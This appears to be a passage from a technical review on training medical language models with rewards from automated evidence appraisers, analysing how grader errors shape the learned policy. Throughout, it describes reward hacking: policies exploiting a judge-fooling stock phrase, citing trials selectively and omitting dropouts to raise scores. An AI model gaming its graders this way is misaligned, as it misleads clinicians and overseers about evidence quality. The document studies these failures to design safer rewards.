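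*Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a run that also used GRPO, but its "evidence" consists of medical examinations. The policy proposes possible diagnoses and the examinations that could help decide between them. A larger model checks whether the diagnoses and examinations fit together, and the reward is higher when the correct diagnosis is near the top of the list. The reward also penalizes attempts to exploit the scoring. The reward doesn't assess the quality of published studies.

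Another approach is to filter the evidence before the model uses it. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* (2025) describes training a model to apply the American College of Radiology's criteria for choosing scans. The system searches PubMed, a database of medical papers, and filters the results for quality. The reward is based on the model's reasoning. The paper cites earlier programs that predicted evidence quality with 60% to 70% accuracy from features such as study design and sample size. A filter that inaccurate would remove some good papers and let some poor ones through. But the model would earn no reward for retrieving papers that the filter overrates, whereas it could if the reward included the same predictions.

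*Med-R²* uses nearly the same hierarchy of study types as Med-R3 to decide which source should take priority when retrieved documents conflict. This use is more limited than rewarding every document that ranks high in the hierarchy, because the ranking matters most when documents disagree. The hierarchy could still favour a badly biased trial over a sound cohort study.

*GAPS* and *Brain AI Scientist* use GRADE terms to write scoring rubrics and to rank studies, but neither describes using the results to train a policy. A developer could turn the *GAPS* rubrics into a reward fairly easily, since the rubrics already score answers, but would then need to check them against human GRADE ratings.

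A developer who wanted to reward risk-of-bias ratings could avoid an automated appraiser by using trials that people have already rated, but public data for this are limited. Huang and colleagues, who built the LogiMed-RoB benchmark, list nine earlier collections of ratings and found that the original papers had released only two as separate public datasets. Their own collection applies RoB 2 to only 201 trials, so a policy that searched a library as large as Med-R3's would mostly find trials that the collection doesn't cover.

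## What appraisal errors would do to a training signal

Neither Med-R3 nor FaithMed rewarded a risk-of-bias rating, so their results don't show how a model would respond to one. But the error rates of appraisers such as o3 and Gemini are known, and simple algebra gives the reward a policy would receive for agreeing with these appraisers.

### What a right rating would earn

Suppose the policy rates a trial as "high risk" or "not high", and earns 1 if it matches the appraiser and 0 if it doesn't. On a trial that human reviewers rated high risk, the appraiser also says "high" with a probability equal to its sensitivity. A policy that answers "high" therefore earns the sensitivity on average, and one that answers "not high" earns 1 − sensitivity. The right rating's expected advantage, before GRPO rescales it, is the difference between the two:

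advantage on high-risk trials = 2 × sensitivity − 1

The same reasoning for the remaining trials gives:

advantage on other trials = 2 × specificity − 1

A perfect appraiser gives an advantage of 1 on both kinds of trial, and one that rates by coin toss gives 0. If the advantage is negative, the policy earns more reward by giving the wrong rating.

The table applies this to the four models that Nyrhi and colleagues tested with RoB 2. The last two columns give the average reward over all 100 trials for a policy that never answers "high" and for one that reproduces every human rating.

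| Appraiser | Advantage, high-risk trials | Advantage, other trials | Reward for never answering "high" | Reward for matching every human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | −0.90 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Grok 3 | −0.60 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Using Gemini or Grok as the grader would reward the policy for missing high-risk trials. With o3, a policy that agreed with human reviewers on every trial would receive only 0.02 more reward than one that never flagged anything. That advantage is uncertain because the estimate comes from 20 high-risk trials. The 95% confidence interval for o3's sensitivity puts the advantage between about −0.32 and 0.48, and the figures from Gandhi's test of the same model give −0.09.

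"Right" here means matching the published human rating. Some of those ratings are probably wrong, so an appraiser that disagrees with them may sometimes be correct. Such errors could easily change the assessment of o3. They are unlikely to account for Gemini's poor results, because the reviewers would have to be wrong about most of the 20 trials they rated high risk.

A developer could try to fix the imbalance by paying more for a matching "high". If that match earns w instead of 1, the right rating comes out ahead on both kinds of trial when

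(1 − sensitivity) / sensitivity < w < specificity / (1 − specificity)

A suitable weight w exists whenever sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, as they do for all four models. It can be anything from about 0.8 to 3.5 for o3, but has to be between 19 and 99 for Gemini. Gemini flagged only two trials, one of them wrongly, so a weight above 19 would let a few such ratings dominate the training.

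### Random and systematic errors

Two appraisers that make very different errors can produce the same average advantage of 0.10. Suppose one flags each of the 20 high-risk trials with a probability of 55%. A policy trained on enough of its ratings would slowly learn to answer "high" on all 20. Suppose the other always flags the same 11 trials and never flags the remaining nine. Its signal would always favor the wrong answer on those nine, so more training would make the policy more likely to get them wrong, even as it learned to rate the other 11 correctly.

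The first kind of error is random and the second is systematic. o3's κ of 0.48 between its own runs suggests a mixture of the two. Nyrhi and colleagues also found that all four models used the three ratings in different proportions from the human reviewers (p < 0.001), leaning towards "some concerns" and "high". A shift in one direction is a sign of systematic error.

Repeating the rating and taking the majority helps only with random error, because the majority converges on the appraiser's most frequent rating, whether or not that rating is correct. Suppose an appraiser flags a high-risk trial in 70% of its runs. The majority of five runs will flag it about 84% of the time. If the appraiser flags the trial in only 30% of runs, the majority of five will flag it about 16% of the time, which is worse than a single run.

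Training uses thousands of ratings, so random errors mostly cancel out. But if an appraiser regularly overlooks missing data, the policy can learn to overlook it too, and may do so even in trials that the appraiser never rated.

### Rewarding a stated probability

A developer could ask the policy for a probability instead of a rating and score it with a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, a forecaster gets the highest expected score by stating the true probability of the event. One example is

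reward = 1 − (q − y)²

where q is the stated probability that the appraiser will rate the trial high risk, and y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. If the appraiser gives that rating with probability p, the expected reward is

1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

The policy can change only the last term, which is zero when q = p. So the best answer is how often the appraiser rates that trial "high". The rule rewards honest uncertainty about the appraiser's rating rather than about the trial.

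The same applies to GRADE levels. If an appraiser rated the low-certainty evidence on probiotics for older children as moderate in 80% of its runs and low in the other 20%, the policy would get the most reward by stating those proportions, however wide the confidence interval around the effect.

A stated probability does preserve information that simple matching throws away. A policy that could tell the two kinds of trial apart, and had learned Gemini's average habits, would state about 5% for trials that humans rated high risk and 1% for the others. Under the matching reward it would answer "not high" to both. If the appraiser's error rates were the same for every trial, a developer could convert q into h, the probability that human reviewers would rate the trial high risk:

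h = (q − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With o3, a stated 40% converts to about 55%. With Gemini the denominator is only 0.04, so a one-percentage-point change in q moves h by 25 points, and the result would be mostly noise. The conversion also fails when the appraiser is better at judging some trials than others, as it usually is.

### Experiments with imperfect verifiers

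Researchers have studied noisy rewards mainly in mathematics and programming, where they can check the true answer. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses GRPO with a verifier that makes random errors. Its central quantity is J, the rate at which the verifier rewards right answers minus the rate at which it rewards wrong ones. When a policy rates a high-risk trial, those rates are the sensitivity and 1 − sensitivity, so J equals the 2 × sensitivity − 1 given above.

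In their simplest model, if p is the share of the policy's answers that are wrong, training changes p at a rate proportional to

−(J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When J is positive, wrong answers gradually disappear, and noise only slows this down. When J is zero the policy drifts, and when J is negative the wrong answers take over. For a policy that is split evenly between right and wrong ratings, o3's J of 0.10 would give a tenth of the push of a perfect grader.

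Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipping some of the verdicts. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | Wrong answers rewarded | Right answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
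| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The effect of training reversed at zero, and a verifier only slightly worse than chance destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. Gemini's −0.90 on high-risk trials is far below any value in this experiment. The theory also predicts that noisy training eventually reaches the same accuracy as clean training, but none of the noisy runs had done so after two passes through the data, which would matter to a developer with a limited budget.

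The two runs at J = 0.3 differed because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. When most answers are wrong and the verifier never rewards them, rewards are rare and their standard deviation is small, so each reward has more weight. Rewarding wrong answers was therefore the more harmful error in this experiment.

Rad and colleagues flipped verdicts at random, which is the mildest kind of error. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested errors more like those of an appraiser with fixed habits. They trained models on mathematics problems with a verifier that accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 5% or 45% of right ones, depending on the answer's format. The verifier always gave the same verdict on a given answer to a given problem. J was 0.75 for one kind of format and 0.35 for the other,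 so the simple theory predicts improvement in both cases. But the model's average accuracy fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% after it.

This is a strong reason not to approve an appraiser solely because its average J is positive. When Cai and colleagues adjusted the training for the verifier's error rates, accuracy rose to between 31% and 32%. One of their two corrections uses the same formula as the conversion from q to h. The corrections have to skip GRPO's usual normalisation, which cancels any simple rescaling of a two-valued reward, so some of the gain may come from skipping that step. To use these corrections, medical developers would need to know the appraiser's error rates, and estimates from 20 high-risk trials are too rough for this.

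The same work compares rewards from a rule-based checker, which extracted the final answer and tested whether it equalled the correct one, with rewards from a language model that judged answers directly. All four trained models had lower average accuracy with rewards from the judge than with rewards from the checker. Llama-3.2-3B scored 12.6% before training, 15.9% after training with the checker, and 8.7% after training with the judge. The judge appears to have been a small model, so a stronger one might do better.

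### Over-optimising a learned reward

Training can also lead a policy to exploit grader errors that testing missed. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which language-model judges, including GPT-4o, accepted 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. Tests on ordinary answers might never reveal this flaw, but a policy that happened to use the phrase would receive higher rewards and learn to use it constantly.

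*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, calls a systematic error exploitable when the policy can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce it. It also cites earlier findings that policies eventually over-optimise a learned reward, meaning the score keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving.

Part of this effect occurs even without an exploitable phrase. Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus a random error, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. If the highest-scoring of eight answers is chosen, on average half of its lead in score comes from error, so the choice improves quality by only half that lead. The danger grows if the policy can learn to cause these errors, because it can then raise the score without improving the answer.

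*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which a verifier consistently misjudged answers with a certain property. Depending on the type of systematic error, training took longer, stopped improving too early, or collapsed. The paper argues that developers need to know the pattern of a verifier's errors, because the overall error rate isn't enough to predict the outcome.

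Average results can also hide harm concentrated in a few areas. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a preregistered study of training on programming tasks whose tests were too weak to catch every bug. Overall performance stayed within the margin the researchers had set in advance, and the share of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow. Yet nearly half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks the researchers could have identified beforehand. A medical appraiser might likewise look harmless on average while rewarding bad judgements about missing data in one specialty. A developer would have to measure the appraiser's errors by domain and by specialty to detect this.

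### What the policy can influence

In these experiments the policy wrote answers to fixed problems. A medical policy that searches for evidence has more freedom, because it also chooses which studies the appraiser will rate.

If the reward rises when cited trials get good ratings, the policy will learn to cite trials that the appraiser rates well, which is partly what the developer wants. In the test by Nyrhi and colleagues, a policy that cited only the trials that o3 left unflagged would cut the share of cited trials at high risk of bias from 20% to about 13% (9 of 71). With Gemini, the share would fall only to 19% (19 of 98). A policy with a large library can do worse than these averages, because it can learn which kinds of reports the appraiser tends to overrate and search for more of them.

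Selective citation matters even more for certainty of evidence. A policy that cites four trials with similar results and omits the three that disagree hides the inconsistency, even if every cited trial is excellent and the appraiser rates each one correctly. To catch this, the grader would need its own list of the relevant trials, which means doing the search that the policy was supposed to do.

The policy may also control what information the appraiser gets about a study. Med-R3's grader labelled the retrieved documents themselves, so the policy couldn't change a label by describing a document differently. FaithMed's grader marked what the policy wrote. If an appraiser worked from the policy's summary of a trial, the policy could raise its reward by not mentioning dropouts or by repeating the trialists' most favourable sentence.

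### Favourable wording in abstracts

Trialists often report their results with "spin", making a treatment look better than the results justify, for instance by emphasising a secondary outcome when the main one showed no clear difference. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether spin sways language models. They used 30 abstracts of cancer trials that described the treatment favourably even though the trials had found no statistically significant benefit on their main outcomes. Earlier researchers had rewritten each abstract without the spin and replaced the treatments' names with neutral labels.

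Yun and colleagues asked 22 models to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. On average, the models scored the spun version 3.38 points higher than the neutral one. Clinicians and researchers who had rated the same abstracts in the earlier study scored the spun version only 0.71 points higher. Every model was more susceptible to spin than the experts were. The experts rated the spun trials as slightly less rigorous than the neutral versions, while the models' ratings of rigour were more favourable to the spun trials than the experts' were.

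The abstracts being compared can differ in content as well as wording. In one published example, on breast cancer, the neutral abstract adds results that the original left out, including death rates and another outcome with no significant difference. A reader who lowers the rating after seeing these results is responding to evidence. But the human experts had the same extra information and changed their ratings much less.

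Models could often recognise the spin when asked. Their average accuracy was 67%, compared with 50% for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97%. Even the models that were good at detecting spin gave spun trials higher ratings, so the ability to detect it evidently didn't ensure that a model allowed for it in a separate judgement.

The spin also carried over into summaries. All 22 models wrote plain-language versions of the abstracts, and three models then rated the treatments from those versions alone. Summaries of spun abstracts scored 2.5 to 4.3 points higher for benefit, depending on which model did the rating. In training, a policy would similarly write answers for a grader to score. The policy could repeat a trialist's optimism without any attempt to mislead, receive a higher reward for it, and so learn to repeat more.

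When Yun and colleagues told the models to look for spin first and then rate the treatment in the same answer, the gap fell from 3.38 points to 1.14. Telling them which abstracts contained spin reduced it to 1.94, and giving them their own earlier verdicts reduced it to 2.59. In a second test, on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, the gap was 1.99 points without help and 2.00 when the models got their own verdicts. GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions for this test and may have removed the spin less thoroughly than people did.

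These models are older and rated the benefit of treatments from abstracts, rather than risk of bias from full reports. An appraiser that reads the methods section and answers RoB 2's signalling questions should be less susceptible, because few of those questions concern how promising the treatment looks. The results are still a good reason to withhold both the abstract and the policy's summary from the grader.

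### Rating trials once, in advance

A developer could rate every trial in the library before training starts and store the ratings, so that the policy's wording would have no effect on them. The developer could also use a slower and better appraiser, run it several times, and have people check a sample.

Software could appraise a whole training library at a manageable cost. Med-R3's library contained 600,000 research papers, and its grader labelled about 4 million retrieved documents during the training of one model. In *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools*, appraising one paper in 2024 cost a median of $0.40 with Claude 3 Opus and about $0.01 with Mixtral, an open model. At those prices, rating every paper once would cost about $240,000 with Claude 3 Opus or $7,000 with Mixtral. Human reviewers would need about 315,000 hours at the 31.5 minutes per trial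 that the Lanzhou team recorded. These are upper limits because many of the papers aren't trials, but a trial with ten outcomes may need several RoB 2 ratings.

If the appraiser rates each trial only once and that rating is stored, any random error recurs whenever the policy cites the trial, so it no longer averages out in training. Storing the proportions of ratings from several runs would avoid this, but would take several times as much computation. Neither approach corrects systematic errors, so the policy can still learn to pick trials that the appraiser overrated. Certainty ratings are also hard to store because they depend on the answer's claim and all the trials relevant to it.

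### Cochrane's ratings as labels

A developer could remove the language model from the grading by using ratings that Cochrane's reviewers have already published. The EvidenceGRADEr dataset has certainty levels for 13,440 bodies of evidence, enough for a substantial training run. The developer could turn each body of evidence into a question and reward the policy for wording its answer to match the published level.

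These labels contain human errors. The simplified two-rating model used earlier for human agreement assumes that two equally accurate teams make independent errors. Under that model, the correct rating's advantage equals the square root of the κ between the teams. The κ of 0.16 for RoB 2 would give an advantage of 0.40, and the 0.42 that raters reached with review-specific instructions would give 0.65. Both advantages are positive, and errors from many separate review teams should be less systematic than those of a single model, so Cochrane's ratings are a safer reward than any appraiser in the table at the start of this section. However, the advantages in that table were measured against human ratings rather than the truth.

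The main gap is coverage, because the dataset stops in June 2020 and leaves out every question that no Cochrane review has addressed. New trials may have changed some of the ratings since then, and public RoB 2 ratings are even scarcer. If the policy can find the Cochrane review in its library, it can also copy the phrase "low-certainty evidence" without appraising anything. Copying is sensible for a medical assistant, but it won't teach the policy what to do when no review exists, so a developer would have to remove those reviews from the search results during training.

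### Checkable facts and coded rules

Another option is to reward only facts that a program can check, such as how many patients the trialists randomised, how many they analysed, and whether the report describes allocation concealment. In the telephone coaching trial that Claude 2 misjudged, the program would compare the policy's answer with 217 of 289 patients. Results with rule-based rewards in mathematics suggest this would work better than asking a model for its opinion.

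Rule-based checkers also make mistakes, mostly by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form. Cai and colleagues cite an analysis of one mathematics dataset in which 38% of the answers a rule-based checker rejected were correct. A medical checker would need to accept both "217 of 289" and "75%" for the same result. Someone would also have to supply the correct facts for thousands of trials.

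Rewarding a model for reporting facts correctly trains the easier part of appraisal. In *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools*, the models' quotations had a median similarity of 99% to the original text, yet no model's ratings were more than 74% accurate. Those models would have learned almost nothing from a reward for accurate quotation. A model trained this way could also select true facts that make a trial look good, which is how much of the spin in abstracts works. The developer can prevent this by requiring the same list of facts for every trial, including unfavorable ones.

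Code can then turn the answers into ratings, which removes one source of error and prevents the policy from arguing for a better overall rating. The developer can also reward individual answers, so the policy still gets credit for a correct answer about randomisation if its answer about missing data is wrong.

But the code passes on any error in the answers, and the overall rating can magnify it. If an appraiser wrongly rates 10% of domains as high risk, and the errors are independent, about 41% of sound trials will be rated high risk overall, because one high-risk domain is enough. Correcting a single domain therefore helps little, as Nyrhi and colleagues found. For GRADE, the policy will also learn the developer's choice of thresholds as fact.

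### Withholding reward where raters disagree

The last remedy is to give no reward when several appraisers disagree, on the theory that answers they share are more reliable. *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools* has the best data on this, although it didn't test risk of bias. Five models assessed 112 systematic reviews with PRISMA, a checklist for reporting, and AMSTAR, a checklist for methods. They also assessed 56 trials with PRECIS-2, which rates how closely a trial resembles ordinary care. Four of the models did each assessment twice and GPT-4 did it once, so each item received nine ratings.

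The researchers kept an item only if enough of the nine ratings matched, and otherwise deferred it to a person. Each cell shows the accuracy of the ratings they kept against human consensus, with the share of items deferred in brackets.

| Tool | One human reviewer | At least 5 of 9 agree | At least 7 of 9 agree | All 9 agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISMA | 89% | 75% (4%) | 83% (35%) | 88% (74%) |
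| AMSTAR | 89% | 74% (6%) | 81% (47%) | 89% (84%) |
| PRECIS-2 | 75% | 64% (18%) | 71% (68%) | 79% (88%) |

These figures come from the preprint, and the journal version gives 29% instead of 18% for the lowest share deferred with PRECIS-2.

The models were about as accurate as one human reviewer on items where they all agreed, but there were few such items. On PRECIS-2, the tool that relies most on judgement, they all agreed on 62 of 504 ratings, and 13 of those were wrong. If training gave a reward only when the models all agreed, 88% of these ratings would receive none. The rest would mostly be easy ones, so the policy would get little training on difficult judgements.

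Filtering also changes which errors remain, because random errors rarely produce nine matching answers. The wrong ratings that pass the filter are mostly mistakes that all the models share, and a policy learns those errors best. The filter reduces the number of shared errors but can't identify the ones that remain.

Pairing a model with a person worked better. When the researchers kept only the items on which one human reviewer and one model agreed, accuracy reached 96% for PRISMA with 35% deferred, 95% for AMSTAR with 30% deferred, and 86% for PRECIS-2 with 71% deferred. These figures are somewhat inflated because the same reviewer had helped form the consensus used as the standard. The method also needs a human rating for every item, which is impossible during a training run but feasible for a few thousand trials rated in advance.

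Disagreement between models and human experts can also show which checklist items need rewriting before anyone uses them as a reward. van der Kuil, Coimbra and colleagues (2026), in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, tried this with GRoLTS, a 21-item checklist for how studies report the statistical modelling of change over time. Five models applied it to 38 studies of post-traumatic stress that experts had already rated. Average accuracy ranged from about 10% on one item to nearly 100% on others.

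Many of the failures had a simple cause. For example, one item asked whether a study reported the number of cases in each group for all the statistical models it had tested. The language models tended to answer yes if they found the numbers for one statistical model, while the experts required them for all. The researchers split this item in two, reworded others, and applied the new version to the same studies. Agreement with the experts (κ) rose from 0.31–0.52 to 0.42–0.73, depending on the language model.

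Part of that gain came from removing four items that had remained ambiguous or were similarly troublesome, which raises agreement without improving anyone's judgement. Better agreement on items also didn't guarantee a better ranking of the studies. GPT-5 mini had the highest κ on the revised checklist, up from 0.52 to 0.73, but the correlation between its ranking of the post-traumatic stress studies and the experts' ranking fell from 0.63 to 0.41. The correlation rose for the other four models. When van der Kuil and colleagues ranked studies using only the items with high agreement, the correlations were between about 0.58 and 0.93. When they used only the items with low agreement, some correlations were close to zero or negative.

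A reward that ranks answers would clearly work better with the high-agreement items, but dropping the others would lose more in RoB 2 than in GRoLTS. GRoLTS covers what a paper reports, and a reviewer can drop an unclear reporting item without losing much. In RoB 2, the questions that cause the most disagreement include whether patients dropped out because of how they were doing and whether their expectations influenced what they reported. A developer who withheld reward on those questions would train a policy that is careful about randomisation but has learned almost nothing about missing data.
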